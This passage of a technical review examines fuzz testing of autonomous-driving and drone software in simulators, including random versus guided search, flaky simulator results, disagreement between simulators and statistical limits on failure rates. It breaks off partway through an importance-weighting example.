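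The chosen tests also produced relatively similar flights. Under the 2026 competition rules, Shrinah and colleagues' tool ranked first for the variety of its obstacles on all three missions, but third or fourth for the variety of its flight paths. They suspect that their limits on obstacle placement contributed more to this similarity than the filter did, but they haven't tested this.

A more cautious filter, which *SimFusion* (2026) uses as a baseline, skips the simulator only if the whole margin of error around a prediction falls on one side of the pass/fail threshold. But the filter estimates that margin from validation data. For the drone network, the error estimated from the training mission's validation data would have been only a third of the actual error on the hardest mission.

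*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) gives evidence that a predictor doesn't have to lead the search to the same few failures. The paper describes Indago, a tool for testing agents that learn by trial and error to park, walk or drive. Indago trains its predictor on the failures that an agent had while learning. It found 50 per cent more failures than an earlier method, and these were 78 per cent more varied on average. But the earlier method also used a failure predictor, so the comparison can't show which failures both methods rejected.

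A simple safeguard is to run a random sample of the rejected candidates. In the example, running a tenth of them would add about 79 runs, or 3.3 hours, for every 1,000 candidates. The average time per failure would rise from 35 minutes to 46, still much less than the 2.1 hours without a filter. The fuzzer would now find an unfamiliar failure about once every 63 hours. Unfiltered testing would take a third as long, so a tester who cares most about new kinds of failure might do better without the filter.

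## Whether guided search finds more than random testing

The case for each of the four approaches is that its signal finds failures that would otherwise take longer to find or stay hidden. But using these signals adds work and delay. A predictor needs training runs, someone has to set a score's weights, and a guided search often has to wait for one group of results before it can create the next. Random testing avoids this because it just draws scenarios from the allowed range and runs them. Guidance is therefore worth using only if it finds more faults than random testing in the same time.

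Only a comparison with a random baseline that is identical except for the guidance can show whether guidance helps a fuzzer find more bugs. Without that comparison, a guided fuzzer that finds 30 bugs may have found them because of its guidance signal, or because it varies more inputs, checks for more kinds of failure, or tests software that fails easily.

### Code coverage and random inputs

Kim and colleagues found that Autoware's code coverage levelled off near 32 per cent early in a six-hour session, while failures kept appearing. AFL can't test Autoware directly, so they measured coverage while DriveFuzz chose scenarios by its own score. The measurement therefore doesn't show how many failures a coverage-guided fuzzer would have found. For most of the session, though, such a fuzzer would have saved hardly any new seeds and kept mutating its old ones, which would probably have made it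 about as good as unguided mutation. AFL might have done slightly better, because it also saves inputs that change how often known code runs.

Sheikhi and colleagues compared a code-coverage fuzzer with random inputs in their simulated car race. Each fuzzer varied the speed commands to make the cars hit each other or the edge of the track. The test included CPSFuzz, purely random commands, Atheris (a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python programs) and Hypothesis (which generates inputs to break a stated property, here that the cars never collide). Each fuzzer had five runs of a million frames, or about 2.8 hours of simulated driving per run. The table gives the medians. The score is CPSFuzz's own measure, which is higher when crashes happen at different points around the lap.

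| Fuzzer | Tests | Share ending in a crash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47% | 21.06 |
| Random | 499 | 84% | 16.34 |
| Hypothesis | 562 | 90% | 13.54 |
| Atheris | 635 | 44% | 3.28 |

Random testing scored five times as high as Atheris, the code-coverage fuzzer. But Atheris differs from CPSFuzz in its mutations as well as its feedback signal. It shuffles bytes and shifts bits, while CPSFuzz inserts, removes and replaces whole commands. Sheikhi and colleagues name Atheris's fine-grained mutations as a main reason for its poor result. The experiment did not include Atheris with its feedback switched off, which might have scored just as badly.

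CPSFuzz's lead over random testing is also hard to interpret, because CPSFuzz was designed to raise this score. Random testing does better on the number of crashes alone, with about 420 in a typical run against about 170 for CPSFuzz.

When the researchers instead counted each cluster of nearby crashes and each isolated crash once, CPSFuzz found 12, Hypothesis 8, random testing 4 and Atheris 1. CPSFuzz comes first on both measures, which makes its lead more convincing, but the order of Hypothesis and random testing depends on the measure.

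Even if CPSFuzz's lead over random testing is real, it may not come from the coverage score. Random testing found few crashes beyond the first 40 per cent of the lap, probably because a car that receives random commands from the start seldom gets further. CPSFuzz starts from stored runs in which the cars did not crash, and changes only a short stretch of them. A fuzzer that did the same but picked the stretch at random might also reach the rest of the track. Comparing CPSFuzz with that version would show how much the score contributes.

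### DriveFuzz with and without its score

Kim and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on Autoware by switching off only DriveFuzz's driving-quality score. They ran each version three times for six hours from the same seed. The guided version found 19 misbehaviours on average, and the unguided version found 10.

All 19 come from three known bugs in Autoware: it fails to brake for traffic that cuts in, to avoid traffic approaching from the side, and to avoid traffic approaching from behind. Earlier testing with the seed had already revealed one of these bugs, so the search started close to a known failure.

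The score therefore made the fuzzer hit the same few faults about twice as often. This is somewhat useful because a developer with 19 examples of a fault can more easily work out what triggers it. But the experiment gives no example of a fault that the unguided version would miss.

Three runs on each side are also very few. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these, one side has the three best results. So even if every guided run had beaten every unguided one, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, one time in ten.

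The PlanFuzz comparison, which ran each version ten times, was a better test. Guidance made the search more than four times as fast as random sampling but revealed no additional flaws. The speedup would matter little when tests run quickly, but with a slow simulator it could reduce a month of testing to a week.

### An advantage that disappeared, and a new one

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to guide the search during each drive as well as between drives. A program called an agent observes the traffic and picks an action, such as making another car brake. It then receives a numerical reward, which is usually higher the closer the drive comes to a failure. Over many drives, the agent should learn which actions lead to failures.

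Haq and colleagues (2023) reported that their reinforcement-learning tester, MORLOT, found more violations than random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found no such advantage.

The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. It drove three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. MORLOT tried to make TransFuser break six requirements, such as staying in its lane and not hitting the vehicle ahead. It could choose among 17 small actions that changed the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian, or the weather and light. Giamattei and colleagues gave each method 20 four-hour runs on each route, twice as many as in the original experiment.

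They traced the original result to a setting in the published code, which the documentation did not at first explain. By default, the program counted a collision found by random testing only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In most collisions, the simulator's sensor detected contact while the calculated distance was still slightly above zero, so the program did not count them. It did count MORLOT's collisions, because MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever the sensor detected contact.

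| Average violations per run | MORLOT | Random, sensor collisions counted | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the default setting, Giamattei and colleagues reproduced the published advantage. The difference disappeared when the same collisions counted for both methods, which a reader could not have predicted from the original numbers.

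MORLOT had learned very little. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. MORLOT described each state by 19 exact numbers, including positions and speeds. The table grew almost as fast as the number of steps, so the agent rarely returned to a recorded state and could seldom use what it had learned. A grid of one-centimetre road blocks would fail for the same reason, by treating nearly identical situations as different.

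The rewards caused a second problem. After breaking the easiest requirements, MORLOT spent the rest of its time trying to break whichever remaining one offered the highest reward. This was often the requirement to avoid hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs. The car regularly came close enough to such objects to earn a high reward, but it never hit one in any of the 60 runs.

Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the agent. They replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar states alike, and gave the agent the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle ahead. Each method again had 20 four-hour runs per route. The new agent caused about twice as many collisions on average as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. All three differences were statistically significant.

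With the same single goal, the table-based agent still did no better than random testing on any route. This suggests that the improvement came from the network rather than from the simpler goal alone.

The left turn shows that a guiding signal can make a search worse than having no signal. The agent received a small reward at every step for bringing the two vehicles close together, and a very large one for a collision. It learned to collect the small reward by keeping the vehicles close without a collision. Random testing did well there partly by luck. Its steering actions tended to cancel out, so the vehicle ahead drove mostly straight, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend, and blocked the lane.

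Most of the collisions also followed one pattern. The vehicle ahead stopped partly in the car's lane, often after hitting something at the roadside, and TransFuser drove into it. As with DriveFuzz, finding twice as many failures may not have revealed any new weakness.

*DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer success. Its agent tested Apollo on four roads, each in four kinds of real-world weather, with 20 repetitions. The agent caused more collisions than random testing and caused them faster. Of the three rewards compared, the best was time to collision, which accounts for speed as well as distance. Such a reward may avoid the problem on the left turn, because two vehicles that stay close together at the same speed are not about to collide. But the researchers trained 12 models before evaluating them, and random testing needs no training, so a full comparison would have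 to include the training drives.

### A random generator that won two competitions

Competitions can be fairer than comparisons run by a tool's own developer, because every entrant has the same missions and the same number of simulations. In the drone competitions mentioned earlier, all the tools test PX4's avoidance software and place obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres.

A pseudo-random generator was the overall winner of both 2025 events, held at the testing conferences ICST and SBFT. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes how the generator places two walls to force the drone into an S-shaped path. The first wall crosses the planned route, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other, and the drone tends to follow the shorter part. The second stands close to the first and at right angles to it,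 so the drone can't swing wide as it turns back towards its goal. Within these rules, the generator picks the first wall's length, angle and position at random.

A low-fidelity simulator then estimates the drone's path. It runs the same planning software as the full simulator but simplifies the drone's motion, which makes it about ten times as fast. Only tests with a small predicted clearance are run in the full simulator.

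This method is random in the sense that the results of one test don't influence how the generator makes the next. But its designers studied how the planner chooses its path and built that knowledge into the generator, and the fast simulator serves as the kind of filter that the prediction approach recommends. The win shows that a search can succeed without feedback between tests if its designers already know where to look, but a tester would need similar knowledge of each new system.

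Shrinah and colleagues later recalculated the 2025 results. The table shows three of the entrants. A lower overall value is better, and a diversity score of 1 means that the evaluated tests had nothing in common.

| Entrant | Evaluated tests with a clearance below 1.5 m | Diversity on the three missions | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random generator | 24 of 57 | 0.82 to 0.87 | 8.5 |
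| Evolv-1 | 20 of 60 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 40 of 60 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 15 |

PALM produced by far the most dangerous flights but finished well behind because the ranking didn't depend only on their number. A pass within 25 centimetres earns five points, while a pass at 1.2 metres earns one point. Extra obstacles and longer flights lower the score, and the organisers rank diversity separately.

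Shrinah and colleagues calculate that their own newer tool, which filters random obstacles with a neural network, would have come first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules. They designed it after seeing the earlier entries and rules, which gave them an advantage.

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 results include a plain random generator, so they can't show whether the guided entrants would have beaten one. Shrinah and colleagues say that purely random placement would find far fewer dangerous flights than the constrained generator behind their training data. The strength of a random baseline therefore depends heavily on what it draws from, as it did in the PGFuzz experiments with filtered and full lists of inputs. If a guided fuzzer uses the filtered list and the random baseline uses the full one, the difference in their results reflects the filter as well as the guidance.

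*SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) included a random baseline for self-driving cars, but the task was to put existing tests in a useful order rather than to find new failures.

### Counting causes instead of outcomes

Several of these comparisons count failures, but testers mainly want to know how many separate faults there are. Counting only outcomes, such as collisions or red-light violations, can underestimate or overestimate the number of faults, because two collisions may have different causes and one cause can produce different outcomes. For example, when Behavior Agent misses a point on its path, it attempts impossible manoeuvres to get back to it instead of planning a new route. In DriveFuzz's tests, this fault led to a collision in some scenarios and to driving out of the lane in others.

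*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between outcomes and causes can be. The study started with 1,000 DriveFuzz runs on Autoware, of which 169 failed. Of these failures, 150 involved a red light, 76 a lane violation, 23 a collision and 10 a car that got stuck, with many involving more than one. Counting outcomes gives four kinds of failure and counting failing scenarios gives 169, but neither figure is the number of faults. The outcomes were also not fully reliable, since a manual check disagreed with DriveFuzz's record in 13 cases.

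Cao and colleagues wanted developers to have several versions of each known failure to check whether a later software update had really fixed it. Their tool identifies the probable cause of a failure and has a language model propose variations that should preserve that cause, such as the same conflict between two vehicles in different weather. For the main evaluation, they ran 180 variants, one from each of six language models for each of 30 failures.

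The car failed in some way in 94 of these runs. Reviewers studied the videos and recorded data and judged that 65 variants clearly kept the original cause, 34 were borderline, and 81 did not keep it. At least 29 of the 94 failures, nearly a third, therefore had no confirmed link to the original cause, although the tool was meant to preserve it.

An ordinary fuzzer makes no such attempt when it mutates a scenario, so a tester can't assume that failures descended from one seed all share a cause, or that each one is new. Somebody has to examine them, in this case two doctoral students, and the judgement is partly subjective.

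A more reliable way to count faults is to repair the suspected fault and rerun every failing scenario. Scenarios that now pass depended on that fault. This requires access to the source code, and some failures will still be hard to count. The Autoware collision with the obstacle at the junction arose from one mistake in perception and another in planning. Repairing either mistake might have prevented the collision, so whether to count one fault or two is debatable.

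A small calculation shows why the choice of count can reverse a comparison. Suppose that software has a common fault and a rare one, and that each method has 144 runs, which is six hours on one simulator at DriveFuzz's speed. A fault that appears in a share p of runs shows up at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^144.

Suppose also that guided search finds the common fault twice as often but the rare one half as often, because it keeps producing the same kind of accident.

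| | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that show the common fault | 10% | 20% |
| Runs that show the rare fault | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Expected failures | 15 | 29 |
| Chance of finding the rare fault | 51% | 30% |
| Expected number of distinct faults | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The guided fuzzer would report nearly twice as many failures and still be the worse choice for finding faults. These rates are invented, but AV-Fuzzer showed a similar pattern in lane-following tests by Cheng and colleagues, where it found more violations than random testing but fewer kinds of violation. Their own BehAVExplor found more kinds than random testing, which is some of the better evidence that guided search can widen the range of violations testers find. However, the kinds are based on how a violation happened, so two of them could still result from the same software fault.

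### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would vary only the signal that guides the search and count the distinct causes of the failures found. It could use several versions of one fuzzer, such as DriveFuzz, all with the same 40 seeds, mutations and oracles. One version would keep mutants that reach new code in any node, a second would keep those with the worst driving scores, and a third would keep those that show new physical behaviour. A fourth would use a predictor to decide which mutants to run.

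A fifth version would keep mutants at random, and it should keep as many as the guided versions do. DriveFuzz's scenarios become more crowded with every cycle, so an unguided version that stayed with nearly empty roads would do worse for that reason alone. A sixth version would generate a new scenario from scratch each time, with a similar number of objects, to test whether mutation helps at all.

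Every version would get the same amount of computing time, including any time spent on measurement, training or waiting. The results should show how many distinct causes of failure each version had found after each hour. This would distinguish a signal that only speeds up the search from one that leads it to faults the other versions never reach.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is a good model for the statistics. It repeats each search ten times, tests whether differences could be due to chance, and measures how large they are. It also covers two driving systems and six road networks, so a result is less likely to depend on one bend, as happened with the left turn.

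The computing would be manageable. Twenty 24-hour runs of each of the six versions would take 2,880 simulator hours, or 29 hours on 100 simulators. Diagnosing the failures would take longer. At 576 simulations per simulator per day and the failure rate that Cao and colleagues observed, the experiment would produce about 11,700 failures. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 1,950 hours to examine them, or roughly a year of full-time work.

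Fixes for known bugs could help automate most of that work. If developers prepared a separate fix for each of the 17 bugs that DriveFuzz found in Autoware, a program could rerun every failure with each fix and record which fix prevented the failure. That would take about 200,000 more runs, or three and a half days on the same 100 simulators. People would then need to examine only the failures that no single fix prevented, without knowing which version of the fuzzer had found them.

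## What a simulated failure, or the absence of one, shows

Rerunning a failed scenario with a fix installed identifies the cause only if the scenario would have failed again without the fix. In many simulators that isn't certain, because tests can be flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail when repeated unchanged.

Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, measured how common flaky tests are in CARLA, the simulator that DriveFuzz uses. They cut the routes of a standard benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each one ten times with the same driving software. In each run, they counted violations of eight rules, such as those against collisions and running red lights. The counts varied between runs in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3 per cent), and 12 scenarios produced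 three or more different results.

In one of the 12, the car met another car at a four-way stop. In some runs it crossed safely, and in others it hit the other car. Sometimes the two cars blocked each other, and in one version of this, the car then tried to push through and hit both the other car and a motorcyclist.

The figure of 31.3 per cent is too high in one respect, because a scenario with one collision in the first run and two in the second counts as flaky even though it failed both times. In the scenario with the most varied results, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's sensor reported anything from zero to five collisions. However, ten runs can also miss rare variation. A scenario that turns out differently one time in 20 would look stable in about 60 per cent of ten-run experiments.

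In a follow-up study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 shorter scenarios in a newer version of CARLA, and 96 of them (43.6 per cent) were flaky. In MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians and used different driving software, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the simulators. But the MetaDrive result shows that simulated driving can be almost fully repeatable.

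### Why a simulator disagrees with itself

CARLA runs on a game engine, whose designers cared more about fast, smooth graphics than about making runs exactly repeatable. Rendering, physics and traffic control can run at the same time on different processor cores, and they don't always finish in the same order. Some simulators also schedule work by the real clock instead of simulated time, so a busy computer can change what happens in the simulated world.

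The order matters even for addition, because computers round after each step. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An error this small is harmless by itself, but in a closed loop it slightly changes the next sensor reading, which changes the next command, and so on. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that such errors grew into the different endings at the four-way stop.

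In their follow-up, Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor data and driving commands from repeated runs, step by step. The runs diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios, and in 217 of them within the first three observations. They therefore attribute most of the variation to how the simulator sets up a scenario. After 12 simulated seconds, the similarity between two runs had fallen below 10 per cent. Their measure multiplies together the similarities of all the readings and commands so far, so even small differences can produce a low score. At 20 steps a second, with one set of readings and one command per step, 12 seconds contain 480 factors, and an average similarity of 99.5 per cent per factor gives a product of about 10 per cent. More than half of the scenarios still ended with the same violations every time.

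*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that in repeated CARLA runs with cars and pedestrians, positions deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres under certain conditions. The variation stayed within acceptable limits only if the computer was at most 75 per cent busy and the simulation stopped at the first collision. A tester who saves money by running several simulators on one machine may therefore get less repeatable results. Autoware hit the obstacle at the junction only if the obstacle stood within a particular 66-centimetre range, so a deviation of 59 centimetres could easily decide whether such a test passes or fails.

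Some of the variation is also hard to detect afterwards. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene. A tester therefore can't check from CARLA's records whether two runs of one scenario had the same traffic.

Ordinary software has flaky tests too. In *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeated fuzzer-generated tests of 36 web services and found flaky tests in 31 of them. They ran each test 100 times in each of two environments. That is practical for a web request, but 100 runs of a single driving scenario, at 150 seconds each, take more than four hours.

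### How flaky tests mislead a fuzzer

A fuzzer that rewards new behaviour may also reward this variation between runs. ASF, for example, saves a seed when the car reaches a new one-metre square of road. If the car's path shifts by half a metre between runs of the same seed, an exact copy of that seed can reach a new square, and ASF saves it again.

A fuzzer that follows a danger score can select mutants that seem more dangerous only because of random variation. Suppose it runs ten equally dangerous mutants once each, and that clearance for each mutant averages 2 metres with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres between runs. The smallest of the ten measured clearances will be about 1.54 metres on average. The fuzzer keeps that mutant for an apparent improvement of nearly half a metre, but repeated runs of it would still average 2 metres. With more mutants per group, the apparent improvement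 is even larger.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied flakiness with two simulators and five test set-ups. According to the summary in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), up to 74 per cent of the tests in some set-ups had hard flakiness, meaning the verdict changed between pass and fail from one run to another. A milder form, soft flakiness, affected between 4 and 68 per cent. Rerunning the tests also changed how many failures the randomised search methods appeared to find. Because the rates vary so widely, testers have to measure flakiness in their own set-up instead of relying on a published figure.

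Flaky failures are also easy to miss. If a scenario fails with probability 0.3, a single run misses the failure 70 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.7^n,

which is 94.2 per cent for eight runs and 96.0 per cent for nine. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance therefore needs nine runs, or about 22 minutes of simulation.

Running every scenario nine times would be a poor way to search, though, because one simulator could test only 64 scenarios a day instead of 576. Suppose that 5 per cent of scenarios contain a failure that appears in three runs out of ten. Running 576 scenarios once each would reveal about nine failures (576 × 0.05 × 0.3), while running 64 scenarios nine times each would reveal only about three. Repetition is more useful after the search, to confirm a failure or check a repair. A single pass is very weak evidence that a repair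 worked, because the scenario would pass 70 per cent of the time even if the repair did nothing. It would pass nine times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring flakiness before an experiment by running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. For important comparisons between two fuzzers, they suggest repeating each generated scenario as well as each search, if time allows.

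Valle and colleagues try to make a failure more repeatable by shortening the test. They adapt delta debugging, an established method that removes parts of a failing input, keeps the shorter input if it still fails, and stops when removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear. One run of a flaky test can't show whether the failure has disappeared, so the researchers repeat the runs and check statistically whether the shorter test still produces the same kind of failure. Their faster versions accept some cuts provisionally and undo them if a later check fails.

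Researchers shortened failing tests for a program that assigns lifts to passengers, a small wheeled robot, and a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns random noise into movements. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. A likely reason is that each extra minute before a failure gives small variations more time to grow. For example, a drone that has to meet a gust at the right moment is more likely to do so if it starts ten seconds away than two minutes away. Part of the improvement could also be a selection effect, because the method keeps a shortened test only if the failure recurs in repeated runs.

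A failure that appears in only three out of ten runs can still be a real weakness. No two approaches to a real junction are identical, so a car that crashes in simulation when another car is a few centimetres further forward may also crash on the road. The miscounted collisions at the barrier, by contrast, came from the simulator alone. Ideally, the simulator repeats exactly and the tester adds variation from a recorded random seed, so that they can explore small differences and replay any run that fails.

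### When two simulators disagree

A perfectly repeatable result can still be wrong about the real world. *SimFusion* gives an idea of how much the verdict depends on the simulator by comparing fast and slow simulators on 592 scenarios. Autoware Mini, a compact relative of Autoware, drove in CARLA and in a simple simulator that supplies exact obstacle positions. FrenetiX, a motion planner, drove in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad.

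The fast and slow simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result for 78.5 per cent of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3 per cent of the FrenetiX ones. But nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios, or about ten, failed in both simulators.

Agreement can be high even if one simulator's failures reveal nothing about the other's. Suppose that two simulators each fail 10 per cent of scenarios, chosen entirely at random. They would agree on

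0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

of the scenarios, with both failing in only 1 per cent. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a fast simulator can find failures. In the SimFusion experiments, most disagreements were failures that the fast simulator missed. Some may have been narrow, since FrenetiX fails a test if it comes within half a metre of another vehicle. Clearances of 48 and 52 centimetres would count as a disagreement even though the two simulated drives were almost the same.

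The tool, SimFusion, trains a classifier on these paired runs to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree. It runs the scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80 per cent, and in the slow one otherwise. The researchers compared this with using either simulator alone for the same length of time. The table shows the average number of failures that the slow simulator confirmed per search.

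| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone. The fast simulator alone did very badly. In the cut-in scenario, it ran about 612 tests per search and found no failures that the slow simulator confirmed. It was also only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slow simulator.

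The classifier explains only part of SimFusion's lead. SimFusion found 17 per cent more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX, than a version that chose the simulator at random. On the highway, this implies that the random version found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the slow simulator found alone. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from mixing the two simulators, perhaps because the search can then try more scenarios in the same time.

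SimFusion ran some scenarios only in the fast simulator. The researchers took a sample of those that passed and repeated them in the slow one, where 20 per cent failed in the emergency-braking case and 16 per cent failed for FrenetiX. The classifier had predicted that the simulators would agree on these scenarios, so a pass in a fast simulator is weak evidence even after careful selection. The failure rate would probably be lower for everyday driving, because the search is designed to produce dangerous scenarios.

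### What agreement between simulators proves

Another response to disagreement between simulators is to trust only failures that occur in several of them. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, apply this criterion during the search. Their tool, MultiSim, generates winding roads for lane-keeping software and runs each road in two simulators. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both simulators, and by a similar distance.

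A sample of the failures was rerun five times in a third simulator, and a failure counted as valid only if the car left its lane all five times. On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47 per cent for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges tests between them, reached 65 per cent.

MultiSim's advantage over single-simulator searches comes partly from the study's design. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two simulators the search had not used, whereas a MultiSim failure had to recur in only one. Single-simulator searches also found more failures in total, and sometimes just as many valid ones. The results depended heavily on the pair of simulators. Even with the same pair, BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of the failures were valid for one driving network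 but only 25 per cent for another.

Requiring two simulators to agree removes false alarms, but it can also remove real failures. If SimFusion's researchers had accepted only failures that occurred in both simulators, they would have kept about ten from 592 scenarios and discarded most of those that the more detailed simulator revealed. A simple simulator can't reproduce a failure that depends on something it leaves out. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, give the example of rigid-body simulators, which can't model a crash accurately because they treat a car as a solid that never bends. Soft-body simulators such as BeamNG.tech calculate how the car deforms, so a failure that appears only in a soft-body simulator may be real.

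Simulators can also share an error, for instance if none of them models glare on a wet road. Finding the cause of a failure is often better evidence of whether it would happen on a real road than reproducing it in a second simulator. Behavior Agent waited forever at stop signs because its code treated them as red lights, so that failure, unlike a skid on a slippery patch, doesn't depend on how well the simulator models tyres. The cause may also be in the simulator itself, as with the three bugs that DriveFuzz found in CARLA.

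### Evidence from real vehicles

Tests on real vehicles are the most direct check on simulated results. Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *SensoDat* that drones behave differently in simulation than in the real world, and differently from one simulation to another. The paired runs in RoboFuzz showed such a difference in a wheeled robot's top speed. The HIFuzz team's real drones had a take-off fault that never appeared in its simulator.

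Other evidence supports simulation. When the PlanFuzz researchers drove a real vehicle between a cardboard box and a bin, the planner decided to stop, which confirmed one of its decisions in simulation. The drive did not confirm how the whole vehicle would behave, because a person was driving.

These cases show that simulators can both miss real faults and predict them correctly, but they don't show how often each happens. To find out, testers could repeat random samples of simulated failures and simulated passes on a closed track. The first sample would show how many simulated failures are real, and the second how many real failures the simulator misses. If 20 sampled passes all passed on the track too, the testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 14 per cent of simulated passes would fail there.

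### The rule of three

That limit comes from a calculation that applies to any series of tests without a failure. Suppose that a vehicle fails in a share p of runs and that a tester makes n independent runs. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

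(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 20 it gives 15 per cent, slightly more than the exact 14 per cent, and for larger n the difference is negligible.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 150 seconds a run |
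|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1 in 192 | 1 day |
| 16,000 | 1 in 5,333 | 28 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 14 years |

With 100 simulators, the last row would take about 52 days, so a large company could do it. But a rate of one in a million may not be low enough. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each made ten such drives a day would have about one failure a day. If one run fails during the test, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester would need about 4.7 million runs, or 22 years on one simulator, to show a rate below one in a million.

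The runs have to be independent, so repeating a scenario adds little. If a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each in a fully repeatable simulator, the last nine runs of each give no new information, and the sample size n is 100 instead of 1,000. If the simulator's results vary between runs, repetitions add some information, but less than new scenarios would.

The rule also limits only the rate of failures that the simulator can show. If the simulator misses half of all real failures, the limit on the real rate is 6/n. More generally, if it misses a share m, the limit is

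3 / (n(1 − m)).

As m approaches 1, the limit becomes useless. If the simulator can't produce a certain kind of failure, even three million clean runs are no evidence that the system is free of it.

### Why the rule fails for guided search

The rule of three assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the driving the vehicle will do. A guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because it searches for unusual and dangerous scenarios. Its runs aren't independent either, since each mutant resembles its parent.

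The failure rate in a guided search therefore can't be used as the failure rate on the road. Autoware failed in 169 of the 1,000 DriveFuzz runs that Cao and colleagues studied, but this doesn't mean it would fail in 17 per cent of ordinary drives. A search without failures is just as hard to interpret. If the fuzzer ran 16,000 variations of one junction, the runs may provide a lot of evidence about that junction but none about motorways.

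With a good fuzzer, a clean result from a guided search may be stronger evidence than the rule suggests, because the search was directed at failures. But the tester first has to show that the fuzzer would have found a failure if one existed. One way is to plant known faults in copies of the driving software, as Lee and colleagues did with satellite functions, and count how many the fuzzer finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, a clean result on the original software is much stronger evidence than if it finds five. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, though, so the result would still not give a failure rate.

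### Weighting unusual scenarios

Importance weighting lets a tester use dangerous scenarios and still estimate the rate for ordinary driving. Each failure counts for less if the test generator produces that kind of scenario more often than real traffic does. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use, and q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. After n runs, the estimate is

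failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed.

The formula works because the generator's probability cancels out. On average, scenario x makes up a share q(x) of the runs, and each failure counts p(x)/q(x), so its failures contribute p(x) in total, the scenario's share of real driving.

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out suddenly in 0.1 per cent of real drives, and that the generator includes such a pedestrian in half of its tests. A failure with a pedestrian then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have a pedestrian. If 50 of those fail and none of the others do, the estimate is

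50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001,

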